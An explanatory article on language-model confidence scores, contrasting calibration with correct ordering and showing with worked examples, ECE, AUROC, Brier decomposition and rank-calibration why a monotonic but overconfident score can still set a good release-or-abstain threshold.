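# Monotonic but Miscalibrated Confidence: When a Ranking of Certainty Is Enough to Control Behaviour

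## Confidence scores, calibration and thresholds

A confidence score is a number, or an ordered label such as "low" or "high", that indicates how sure a person or system is that an answer is right. Weather forecasters, doctors and language models all give such scores, and people use them to decide which answers to act on and which to check first. Many of these scores are inaccurate as probabilities. Suppose a system gives one batch of answers a score of 95% and another a score of 70%, but only 75% of the first batch and 30% of the second are right. Anyone who took either score at face value would be badly misled. Yet the batch with the higher score is still the more reliable one, so a person who has to withhold some of the answers can tell from the scores which ones to withhold. The question is how much people can do with scores that rank answers correctly but are wrong as probabilities.

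Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and put a probability on each. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The stated probabilities averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model produced nine. Although the probabilities were far too high, the model mostly did better on problems it rated higher: it solved three of the 61 rated below 70% (5%) and six of the 26 rated at 70% or above (23%). The exception was the one problem in the top band, at 90%, which it did not solve. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, because there were only nine successes and several came from linked problems solved by the same argument.

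### Where a language model's confidence comes from

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts existing methods for estimating a language model's confidence into three families: those based on token probabilities, those based on agreement among repeated answers, and those based on the confidence the model states when asked.

Token probabilities are the most direct. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one:

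$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{L(y;\,x)}}{\sum_{z} e^{L(z;\,x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $L(y;x)$ is the logit of token $y$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so the probability of that letter can serve as the score. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) used this score with 14 chat models in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. Scoring a longer answer requires combining the probabilities of its tokens. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean so that length alone does not lower an answer's score. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$.

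An answer's token probability is the probability of writing those words at that point in the text. A true answer can have a low one simply because there are several other ways to phrase it. Kim and Kang showed how much the score also depends on context. Using five open models and four sets of questions, they held every answer fixed and measured its token probability in different contexts. The scores averaged 0.149 right after the bare question and 0.732 inside the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability, although the answers and their accuracy were the same. The context also changed the order of the answers, which is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to use the scores as a ranking.

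Developers often keep token probabilities private. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that commercial interfaces provide none for GPT-5, for Google's models since Gemini 3.0 Pro, or for any Claude model, though they offer some access for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in certain configurations. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), seven of the nine models tested exposed no token probabilities. For the other two, between 65% and 94% of the scores were above 0.99, too tightly clustered to be informative.

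The alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 multiple-choice questions and asks for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100 on each, where 25 corresponds to a blind guess among four options. Verbal confidence like this takes a single call and works with any model, but many models use very little of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the right ones.

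Larger models can also bunch their confidence scores near the top of the scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six commercial models 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, averaging 98.5, and 83% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its scores more widely. It gave 97 answers a confidence of 90 or above, of which 95% were right, and 20 answers a confidence in the eighties, of which 65% were right. Sánchez audited the automatic grader and found that it rejected some correct answers over their format, such as a date in a different style, so the real gap between GPT-5.6-sol's confidence and its accuracy is probably smaller. The grader's errors don't affect the bunching, and scores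 this close together are of little use for ranking answers by certainty.

Confidence can also be measured by asking a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and taking the share of samples that give the most common answer. If 40 samples out of 50 agree, the score is 80%. This method needs neither access to the model's internals nor the model's self-reported confidence, but it takes 50 calls where verbal confidence takes one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 such samples and found two further problems. With four options, the score can hardly drop below 25% even when the model is purely guessing, so the lowest part of the scale is not used. A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. OpenAI's gpt-4.1, a model from 2025, reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases on a set of graduate-level science questions,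 and 48% of those answers were wrong.

Some methods combine features of more than one family. In P(True), which Ding also tested, the model judges whether its own answer is true or false, and the score is the probability of the token "true". None of the methods in these families guarantees that answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time.

### Calibration, overconfidence and ECE

That guarantee is what calibration means. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. In symbols,

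$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Calibration must hold for every $p$, not just on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, an example that goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid. A minimal requirement is that the average forecast match the share of days on which it rains. Dawid's stricter requirement, from 1982, applies to each forecast value separately, so it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast and about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast.

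Overconfidence is the familiar form of miscalibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measures it as mean confidence minus accuracy. Across 11 models from 2024 and 2025, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 percentage points. The gap varied by task. When the task was to guess a person's age at death to within one year, stated confidence was 34% and the true probability was just under 10%. On the easiest question sets, most models were underconfident.

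Since errors in opposite directions cancel in a plain average, researchers usually report the expected calibration error, or ECE. The recipe is to sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by their confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, drop the sign, and average the gaps with weights for the number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

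where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Take a system that attaches 90% to half its answers and gets 80% of those right, and attaches 60% to the other half and gets 70% of those right. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so its overconfidence is zero. Its ECE is 10 points.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If both halves of that system are put into one wide bin, its ECE also drops to zero, although the system itself hasn't changed. There is no agreed choice of bins. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten equal bins, Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%, and Khaitan and colleagues use five, starting at 50%. In the conjecture study the choice hardly matters, because the model was overconfident in every band. The ECE there is 51.3 points, almost exactly the difference between the model's average stated confidence and its success rate.

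### Thresholds, coverage and selective accuracy

A score becomes a means of control once somebody sets a threshold. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, state the usual rule. If the score is at or above a value $\tau$, the system gives its answer; below $\tau$ it abstains. In practice, abstaining may mean silence, an "I don't know", or handing the case to a person. Two quantities describe what happens at a given threshold:

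$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers at or above } \tau}{\text{all answers}}, \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \frac{\text{right answers at or above } \tau}{\text{answers at or above } \tau}$$

The two belong together, since a system can often look very accurate by answering almost nothing. (If it answers nothing at all, selective accuracy is zero divided by zero, and Rabanser and Papernot simply set it to zero.)

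For the conjectures, a threshold of 0.75 keeps 17 of the 87 problems, a coverage of 20%. The model solved four of the 17, so selective accuracy is 23.5%, against 10.3% with no threshold. This increase would help a mathematician with limited time, but the threshold also discards five of the nine problems that the model solved. At a threshold of 0.9, only one problem remains, and selective accuracy falls to zero because the model did not solve it. So few cases provide very little evidence about the score.

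The model can apply the threshold itself, instead of leaving this to an outside program. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding the instruction "Answer only if you are > t confident" to the question and letting the model abstain by answering "I don't know". The model must then compare its own confidence with $t$ and act on the result, whereas Rabanser and Papernot's rule only needs the model to supply a score.

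### Two systems

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Two systems each answer 1,000 questions. The *graded* system uses five levels of confidence, with 200 answers at each. The *flat* system gives every answer a confidence of 60%.

| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 99% | 200 | 180 | 90% | 9 |
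| Graded | 95% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 20 |
| Graded | 90% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 30 |
| Graded | 80% | 200 | 90 | 45% | 35 |
| Graded | 70% | 200 | 60 | 30% | 40 |
| **Graded, all answers** | 86.8% on average | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | **ECE 26.8** |
| **Flat, all answers** | 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | **ECE 0** |

The graded system is overconfident at every level, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widens as confidence falls. Answers at 70% confidence are right only 30% of the time. Each level holds a fifth of the answers, so the ECE is the simple average of the five gaps, (9 + 20 + 30 + 35 + 40) / 5 = 26.8 points. The scores are therefore unreliable as probabilities, but they are monotonic, or correctly ordered, because accuracy falls at every step down the table, from 90% to 30%.

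The flat system is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer, so its calibration needs no correction. It passes even Dawid's strict test, as does a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same example, a constant 0.6, to show that confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones at all.

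Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for well-calibrated confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but its scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. The model had mostly shifted its answers among a few confidence values it used often, until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

The two systems get the same number of answers right, and the flat one is better calibrated by 26.8 points on the usual measure. Which system is easier to control if someone must decide whether to release or hold back each answer using only its score?

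## How a correct ordering differs from calibration

Only the graded system helps that person decide which answers to release. Its answers at 99% confidence are right three times as often as its answers at 70%, so holding back the low-scoring answers removes more errors than right answers. With the flat system, the person can only release all the answers or none. This difference comes from the order of the scores, not their calibration, and scores can be correctly ordered in a strong sense or in rather weak ones.

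### Three senses of a correct order

In the strongest sense of a correct ordering, the score is ordered case by case, meaning that it is a strictly increasing function of each answer's true chance of being right. An answer with a better chance than another has a higher score, and two answers with the same score have the same chance.

The phrase "true chance" can mean several things. When a language model samples its answers at random, the chance for a question could be the share of samples that would be right. Once the model has given an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so its chance is 1 or 0, and a score ordered case by case would have to separate every right answer from every wrong one. There are also intermediate readings, such as the chance given everything one could know about the question without looking up the answer.

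Monotonicity is a weaker condition than calibration. It requires only that accuracy at each score level never falls as the score rises. This condition applies to groups of answers, and the graded system meets it.

In the weakest sense, an ordering is correct if a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one more often than not. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, which must exceed 0.5.

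A score that is ordered case by case is always monotonic, because all the answers at a given level have the same true chance of being right. That chance is the level's expected accuracy, and it rises with the score. But a monotonic score is not necessarily ordered case by case, because a level's accuracy is an average. Suppose that 20 of the graded system's answers at 99% confidence concern tax law and are all wrong, while 20 of its answers at 70% also concern tax law and are all right. The system can still get 180 of 200 answers right at 99% and 60 of 200 at 70%. The score is then monotonic over the whole set, even though it ranks the wrong tax answers above the right ones.

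*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes a similar point about calibration, that a score can be calibrated over a whole benchmark and badly off within one topic. It also reports a test that bears on case-by-case ordering and doesn't require knowing the true chances. Some questions take two steps, such as naming the country where the director of a certain film was born. If the experimenter supplies the director's name, the remaining question should be no harder than the original, so the model's confidence should not drop. The test used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model, and measured confidence as agreement among 16 sampled answers. Confidence dropped on 31% of the questions, though some of those drops may be noise, since 16 samples give only a rough estimate of agreement. The same kind of score had an AUROC of 0.825 on a separate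 set of factual questions, so good overall separation does not show that individual cases are in order.

### AUROC and the shape of the ROC curve

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the graded system, this curve plots the share of all right answers that pass a confidence threshold (the hit rate) against the share of all wrong answers that pass it (the false alarm rate). The threshold starts at 99% and drops one level at a time.

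| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30% | 5% |
| 95% | 55% | 17.5% |
| 90% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 65% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate and joins the points with straight lines, starting from zero on both axes. The area under it equals a probability, which Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, write in a form that counts ties as half:

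$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{right}} > S_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{right}} = S_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $S_{\text{right}}$ and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ are the scores of a random right answer and a random wrong one. The graded system has 600 right and 400 wrong answers, which make 240,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 160,500 pairs and the same score in 39,000, so the AUROC is (160,500 + 19,500) / 240,000 = 0.75. Every pair is a tie in the flat system, so its AUROC is 0.5.

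This calculation uses only the order of the scores, so replacing the five confidence levels with the numbers 1 to 5 would leave the AUROC at 0.75.

The shape of the curve contains more information than its area. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, proved that the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, exactly when the score is monotonic. The slope of each level's segment is that level's share of all right answers divided by its share of all wrong ones. For the graded system the slopes are 6, 2, 1, 0.55 and 0.29, and they fall because accuracy falls. The theorem also explains why a monotonic score does better than chance. A concave curve from the bottom left corner to the top right can't dip below the diagonal, and it coincides with the diagonal only if accuracy is the same at every level, so the area is above 0.5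 whenever accuracy varies.

A score can do better than chance without being monotonic. Suppose an *inverted* system has the same five confidence levels, with 200 answers at each, but accuracies of 60%, 95%, 80%, 45% and 20% from most to least confident. It also gets 600 answers right, and its AUROC is about 0.72, only a little below the graded system's. Yet its most confident answers are right just 60% of the time, the same as its average over all answers. A threshold of 99% therefore lets through 20% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, as random selection would. An AUROC of 0.72 is "moderate" on the verbal scale that Gneiting and Vogel propose, which is fair for the score as a whole but misleading for anybody who plans to release only the most confident answers.

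Small inversions are common in real data and often due to luck. Gneiting and Vogel note that curves drawn from samples are typically not concave, and the study of open conjectures fails the test because the model did not solve the one problem it rated at 90%. The standard repair algorithm merges neighbouring levels until no inversion is left. For the inverted system, it merges the top three levels into one with an accuracy of 78%, which raises the AUROC to 0.75. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) calls the result the best achievable curve, which is true if the original order must be respected. Without that constraint, one could move the answers at 99% confidence down to third place, which would give accuracies of 95%, 80%, 60%, 45% and 20% and an AUROC of 0.81.

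### Calibration without separation, and the reverse

Every perfectly calibrated score is monotonic, because if answers with a score of $p$ are right a fraction $p$ of the time, accuracy must rise with the score. But this can be trivially true, as it is for the flat system, which gives every answer the same score.

Plaut and colleagues imagine the opposite case, a model that assigns 0.9 confidence to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. If it gets 60% of its answers right, its ECE is 38 points, higher than the graded system's 26.8. Its AUROC is still 1, and a threshold of 0.85 would release all its right answers and none of its errors.

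The graded and inverted systems offer a less extreme comparison. Neither is underconfident at any level, so the ECE of each is its average confidence minus its overall accuracy, which is 86.8% − 60% for both. A reader couldn't tell from the ECE alone that one system's most confident answers are its most accurate, while the other's are mediocre.

Calibration and separation may still be related in practice. Matta and colleagues compared three confidence scores for the same Qwen model on 1,500 factual questions. They measured calibration with a variant of ECE that squares the gaps, averages them, and takes the square root.

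| Score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.251 | 0.825 |
| P(True) | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 |

Here the best-calibrated of three different signals also separated right from wrong answers best. But adjusting a single signal can improve its calibration without improving that separation, as Wang and colleagues found when they trained a model for well-calibrated confidence.

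### The Brier score

Many researchers also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) gives a common reason for using it: a model that guesses between two options and always states 50% has no calibration error, but the Brier score still penalises its uninformative confidence. So one might expect the Brier score to favour the graded system over the flat one.

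The meteorologist Allan Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), split the score into three terms that make it possible to check. With $p_k$ for the stated probability at level $k$, $a_k$ for the accuracy there, $n_k$ for the number of answers and $\bar a$ for overall accuracy,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a\,(1 - \bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

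Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error, so zero is perfect. Resolution is the variance of accuracy across the levels. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right.

The formula can be derived one level at a time. The mean squared error at a level is the variance of its outcomes, $a_k(1 - a_k)$, plus $(p_k - a_k)^2$, and a perfectly chosen probability removes only the second term. At the graded system's top level, the two terms are 0.09 and 0.0081. The average variance within levels equals the total variance of the outcomes, $\bar a(1-\bar a)$, minus the resolution, which is the variance between levels.

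The graded system's squared gaps average 0.084 (its reliability error), and the squared distances of its accuracies from 60% average 0.045 (its resolution). Its Brier score is therefore 0.084 − 0.045 + 0.24 = 0.279. The flat system has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.24.

| System (all 60% right, uncertainty 0.24) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
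|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.084 | 0.045 | 0.279 | 0.75 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Inverted | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.278 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 if right, 0.8 if wrong | 0.262 | 0.240 | 0.262 | 1.00 |
| Graded, after recalibration | 0 | 0.045 | 0.195 | 0.75 |

The flat system therefore gets a better Brier score than the graded one, even though its scores can't separate any error from a right answer. It also gets a better score than Plaut and colleagues' hypothetical model, whose scores separate them perfectly. The Brier score rewards resolution, but here the penalty for overconfidence is larger than that reward.

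Recalibrating the graded system reverses the result. Its 99% becomes 90%, its 95% becomes 75%, and so on down to 30% at the bottom. The answers and their order don't change, so the AUROC is still 0.75, but the Brier score drops to 0.195. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* interprets reliability as the reduction in Brier score from recalibration, here 0.279 − 0.195 = 0.084. It interprets resolution as the advantage of the recalibrated scores over a constant forecast of the average, here 0.24 − 0.195 = 0.045.

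The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. Walz and colleagues quote a 2004 medical statistics paper as saying that discrimination "cannot be improved by any adjustment". This is right about Murphy's resolution, since giving the levels new numbers leaves it unchanged and merging levels can only lower it. It is not quite right about AUROC, which rose from 0.72 to 0.81 when the inverted system's top level moved to third place. The measures differ because Murphy's resolution ignores direction. The inverted system has more resolution than the graded one, 0.069 against 0.045, because its accuracies are further apart. A user who learned the accuracy of each level could exploit that, but one who trusted the order would be worse off.

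*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUROC less interpretable and less useful for deployment than calibration because it doesn't test whether the confidence numbers mean anything. The objection has some force, because a user of the graded system who has no cases with known outcomes can't find out that answers given 95% confidence are right 75% of the time. But someone choosing by calibration alone would pick the flat system, which is useless for deciding which answers to release. Reporting both measures, as *CALIBER* (2026) does, seems sensible.

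### Calibration and resolution in psychology

Psychologists draw the same distinction when they study metacognition, the ability to judge one's own answers. They call the two properties calibration and resolution, or bias and sensitivity. Bias is a general tendency towards high or low confidence, and sensitivity is the degree to which confidence is higher when the person is right. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) illustrate the difference with a woman who gets 60% of a general knowledge test right and gives 90% confidence to each right answer and 80% to each error, the same pattern that Plaut and colleagues imagined for a model. Fleming and Lau say her resolution would be even higher if she spread her ratings further apart. But by Murphy's formula, which they print, her resolution is already at its maximum of 0.24 because one confidence level contains only right answers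 and the other only errors, so wider ratings could improve only her calibration.

Measuring sensitivity without also measuring bias has proved difficult. In 1984, Thomas Nelson recommended the gamma correlation, which compares the confidence in every right answer with the confidence in every wrong one, discards ties in confidence, and subtracts the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order. The graded system's gamma is 0.60. Fleming and Lau object that gamma also depends on how readily a person claims to be sure.

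Gamma depends partly on how readily a person says "sure", as the graded system's numbers can show. Two people might feel its five degrees of certainty but be allowed to report only "sure" or "unsure". A cautious person who says "sure" only at the highest degree gets a gamma of 0.78, and a bold person who says "sure" at every degree but the lowest gets 0.66, although both have the same underlying sense of when they are right. Their AUROC is the same, 0.625. Fleming and Lau prefer AUROC to gamma for this reason and describe it as free of bias. That slightly overstates the case when the scale is this coarse, because a third person who says "sure" at the top two degrees would get an AUROC of 0.69. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* explains that bias should not count because people can choose to use the high or low end of a scale, and such a choice should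 not change the estimate of their ability. Gamma is still used, for instance as the measure of resolution in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*.

Another drawback of AUROC for psychologists is that it depends on how well people do the task itself. Someone who guesses blindly between two options can't tell the right guesses from the wrong ones, because the right ones are right only by chance. On an easier task, people have more evidence to go on, and their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better. One person may therefore have a higher AUROC than another just from being better at the task.

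Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced a measure called meta-d′ to deal with this. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well a person can tell two stimuli apart, as the distance between the average internal signals the stimuli produce, in units of the noise. Given a person's d′ and any preference for one response over the other, the theory predicts how well their confidence would separate right from wrong answers if it drew on all the evidence behind the decision. Meta-d′ reverses this calculation to find the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. If meta-d′ equals d′, the person's confidence is as informative as it could be. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7, 30% of the evidence available for the decision was lost when the person rated their confidence.

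This correction is less useful to someone deciding which answers to release. They care about how well the scores separate right from wrong answers on the questions at hand, regardless of whether that separation comes from good self-knowledge or from easy questions.

### Rank-calibration for language models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, turned the monotonic sense of ordering into a measure for language models. They saw two practical problems with the existing measures. ECE needs scores between 0 and 1, but some uncertainty measures can exceed 100. AUROC needs every answer to be either right or wrong, but researchers often grade free-form answers on a sliding scale, such as word overlap with a reference answer, so they have to choose a cut-off above which an answer counts as right. When Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on trivia questions,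 a score based on token probabilities looked worse than its rivals with a cut-off below 0.2 and better than all of them with one above 0.8.

Their alternative compares two rankings of the same answers, one by confidence and one by the average correctness of answers at that level of confidence. A score is rank-calibrated if the rankings agree. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average distance between them:

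$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_{C}\,\Bigl|\,P\bigl(a(C') \ge a(C)\bigr) - P\bigl(C' \ge C\bigr)\Bigr|$$

where $C$ and $C'$ are the confidence scores of two independently drawn answers and $a(c)$ is the average correctness at confidence $c$. The graded system has an RCE of zero. For the inverted system, the estimator that Huang and colleagues recommend gives 0.20, mainly because the top level by confidence is only third by accuracy. RCE therefore picks up an inversion that ECE misses entirely and that barely shows in the AUROC.

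The paper also shows that, when answers are simply right or wrong, a score is rank-calibrated if and only if some strictly increasing map turns it into a calibrated one, as happened when the graded system's 99% became 90%. When RCE and ECE are both above zero, they can vary independently, since some score has each combination of values up to one half. An order-preserving map can't reduce RCE, so Huang and colleagues suggest sorting the scores into bins and replacing each score with the average correctness of its bin, which can change the order. With GPT-3.5 on a set of reading comprehension questions, this cut the RCE of one uncertainty measure from 0.100 to 0.037.

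The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists RCE as an option for tasks where right-or-wrong accuracy does not fit. Walz and colleagues question whether RCE was needed. They extended AUROC to graded outcomes and applied it to Huang and colleagues' data, in 180 combinations of model, question set, uncertainty measure and correctness measure. For Llama-2-7b, a small model from Meta, 14 of the 20 values on the reading comprehension questions were below 0.5, meaning that less certain answers tended to be better. Walz and colleagues find their measure easier to interpret than RCE because 0.5 always corresponds to random scores.

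RCE has no such fixed point. The flat system gets a perfect RCE of zero, because all its scores are tied and there is no order to get wrong. Adding a tiny random amount to each score, so that no two were equal, would raise its RCE to one half, although the scores would be just as uninformative.

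## Why a correct ordering is enough for a yes-or-no decision

A person who must release or withhold an answer doesn't need to know exactly how likely it is to be right, only whether it is likely enough. A correctly ordered score can therefore lead to the right decisions even if every number on its scale is wrong. The argument for this has five premises:

1. There are only two options for each answer, to release it or to abstain.
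2. The stakes are the same in every case. A right answer always gains the same amount, and a wrong one always loses the same amount.
3. The score is monotonic, so accuracy never falls as the score rises.
4. Whoever makes the decision can place the threshold anywhere on the scale.
5. The population of cases is stable, so that future answers at each score will be right as often as past ones.

If all five hold, some single threshold earns at least as many points, on average, as any other rule that uses only the score.

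### The break-even probability

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. Releasing an answer that has a chance $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p - c\,(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c.$$

This is at least zero, the value of abstaining, when

$$p \ge \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is 50% if an error loses as many points as a right answer gains, 66.7% if it loses twice as many, and 90% if it loses nine times as many. Abstaining may also lose points, for example because a person has to take over the case. In general, the break-even probability is the value of abstaining minus the value of a wrong answer, divided by the value of a right answer minus the value of a wrong one. If a right answer gains 1 point, an error loses 2, and handing over a case loses 0.1, the break-even probability is 1.9/3,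 or 63.3%.

To get from here to a threshold on the score, consider any rule that sees only the score. It can't tell apart two answers with the same score, so all it can do is choose what share of them to release. Let $n(s)$ be the number of answers with score $s$, $a(s)$ their accuracy and $r(s)$ the share released. The expected total is

$$\sum_s n(s)\,r(s)\,\bigl[(1+c)\,a(s) - c\bigr].$$

Each score contributes its own term, so the best rule releases everything at scores where accuracy reaches the break-even probability and nothing at other scores. Because the score is monotonic, if accuracy reaches break-even at one score, it also reaches it at every higher score. The best rule therefore releases everything at or above some threshold $\tau$ and nothing below it.

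The proof doesn't depend on the size of the scores. If $f$ is any strictly increasing function, $f(s) \ge f(\tau)$ exactly when $s \ge \tau$, so rescaling the scores and moving the threshold to match selects the same answers. Choosing the threshold still requires estimating the accuracies from cases with known outcomes. The proof also assumes that $c$ is the same in every case. If errors do more harm in some cases than in others, the break-even probability varies, and one threshold no longer suits every case.

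### The two systems with an error cost of 2

With $c = 2$, the graded system earns the following totals at its five possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Released | Right | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | 180 | 20 | +140 |
| 95% | 400 | 330 | 70 | **+190** |
| 90% | 600 | 450 | 150 | +150 |
| 80% | 800 | 540 | 260 | +20 |
| 70% | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | −200 |

A user who took the stated confidence literally would compare it with the break-even probability of 66.7%. Every answer has a stated confidence of at least 70%, so they would release all 1,000 and score −200 points, which is worse than never answering. With a threshold of 95%, they would release 400 answers and score +190. They could also recalibrate the scores first, which turns 95% into 75% and 90% into 60%, and then use 66.7% as the threshold. This would release the same 400 answers and give the same score.

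Choosing the best threshold also doesn't require a precise value for $c$, the penalty for an error. A threshold of 95% is best whenever the break-even probability is between 60% and 75%, which corresponds to $c$ between 1.5 and 3.

The flat system states 60% for every answer, which is below break-even, so a user who took it literally would release nothing and earn 0. This is the right decision, because each answer is worth −0.2 points on average and no rule based on the system's single score can earn more than 0. Good calibration prevents a loss of 200 points here, but it can't produce a gain.

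Monotonicity guarantees that the best single threshold earns as much as any other rule based on the score. The inverted system, whose most confident answers are right only 60% of the time, lacks this guarantee. Its best single threshold, 90%, earns +210, but that total includes a 40-point loss on the answers at 99% confidence. A rule that released only the answers at 95% and 90% would earn +250. A monotonic score still isn't necessarily worth more than a non-monotonic one, since even +210 is more than the graded system can earn.

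### What a stronger or weaker ordering would guarantee

A monotonic score gives the best of the rules that use only the score. Someone who knows more about the cases may do better. In the tax law example, a person might know that the 20 tax answers at 99% confidence were wrong and the 20 at 70% were right. Starting from the 95% threshold, they could withhold the wrong answers, saving 40 points, and release the right ones, gaining 20, which would raise the total from 190 to 250.

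If the score is ordered case by case, no other rule can improve on the threshold in this way. The best possible rule releases an answer whenever that answer's chance of being right reaches break-even. Because the score rises strictly with that chance, this rule is also a threshold on the score. The strength of the guarantee depends on which sense of "true chance" applies. In the strictest sense, where every answer's chance is 1 or 0, the threshold releases all 600 right answers and no wrong ones, for 600 points.

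An AUROC above 0.5 guarantees much less. It implies that at least one threshold gives a selective accuracy above the system's overall accuracy, but that accuracy may still be too low to make answering worthwhile. With $c = 9$, the break-even probability is 90%, and every threshold that releases any of the inverted system's answers loses points. The best threshold therefore releases nothing, even though the 200 answers at 95% confidence are right 95% of the time and would earn 100 points alone.

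### Chow's rule and the Neyman–Pearson lemma

Rabanser and Papernot trace the option to abstain back to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 studied machines that read printed characters. These machines can name a character or reject the image, for instance so that a person can look at it. Chow's rule is to reject an image when the probability of the most likely character is below a cut-off that depends on the costs. In a 1970 paper, Chow wrote the cut-off as $1 - t$, where $t$ is the cost of rejecting minus the cost of a correct reading, divided by the cost of an error minus the cost of a correct reading. If rejecting costs 0, a correct reading costs −1 and an error costs $c$, then $t$ is $1/(1+c)$ and the cut-off is the break-even probability $c/(1+c)$. Chow also showed that this rule has the lowest error rate for any given rate of rejection.

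Chow's rule assumes that the machine has access to the true probabilities. The argument from monotonicity makes two weaker assumptions instead, that the scores are in the right order and that someone has set the threshold correctly.

An older result leads to the same conclusion without assigning penalties to errors. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson studied how to decide between two hypotheses, here that an answer is right and that it is wrong. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. By their lemma, accepting the observations with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest possible hit rate for any given false alarm rate.

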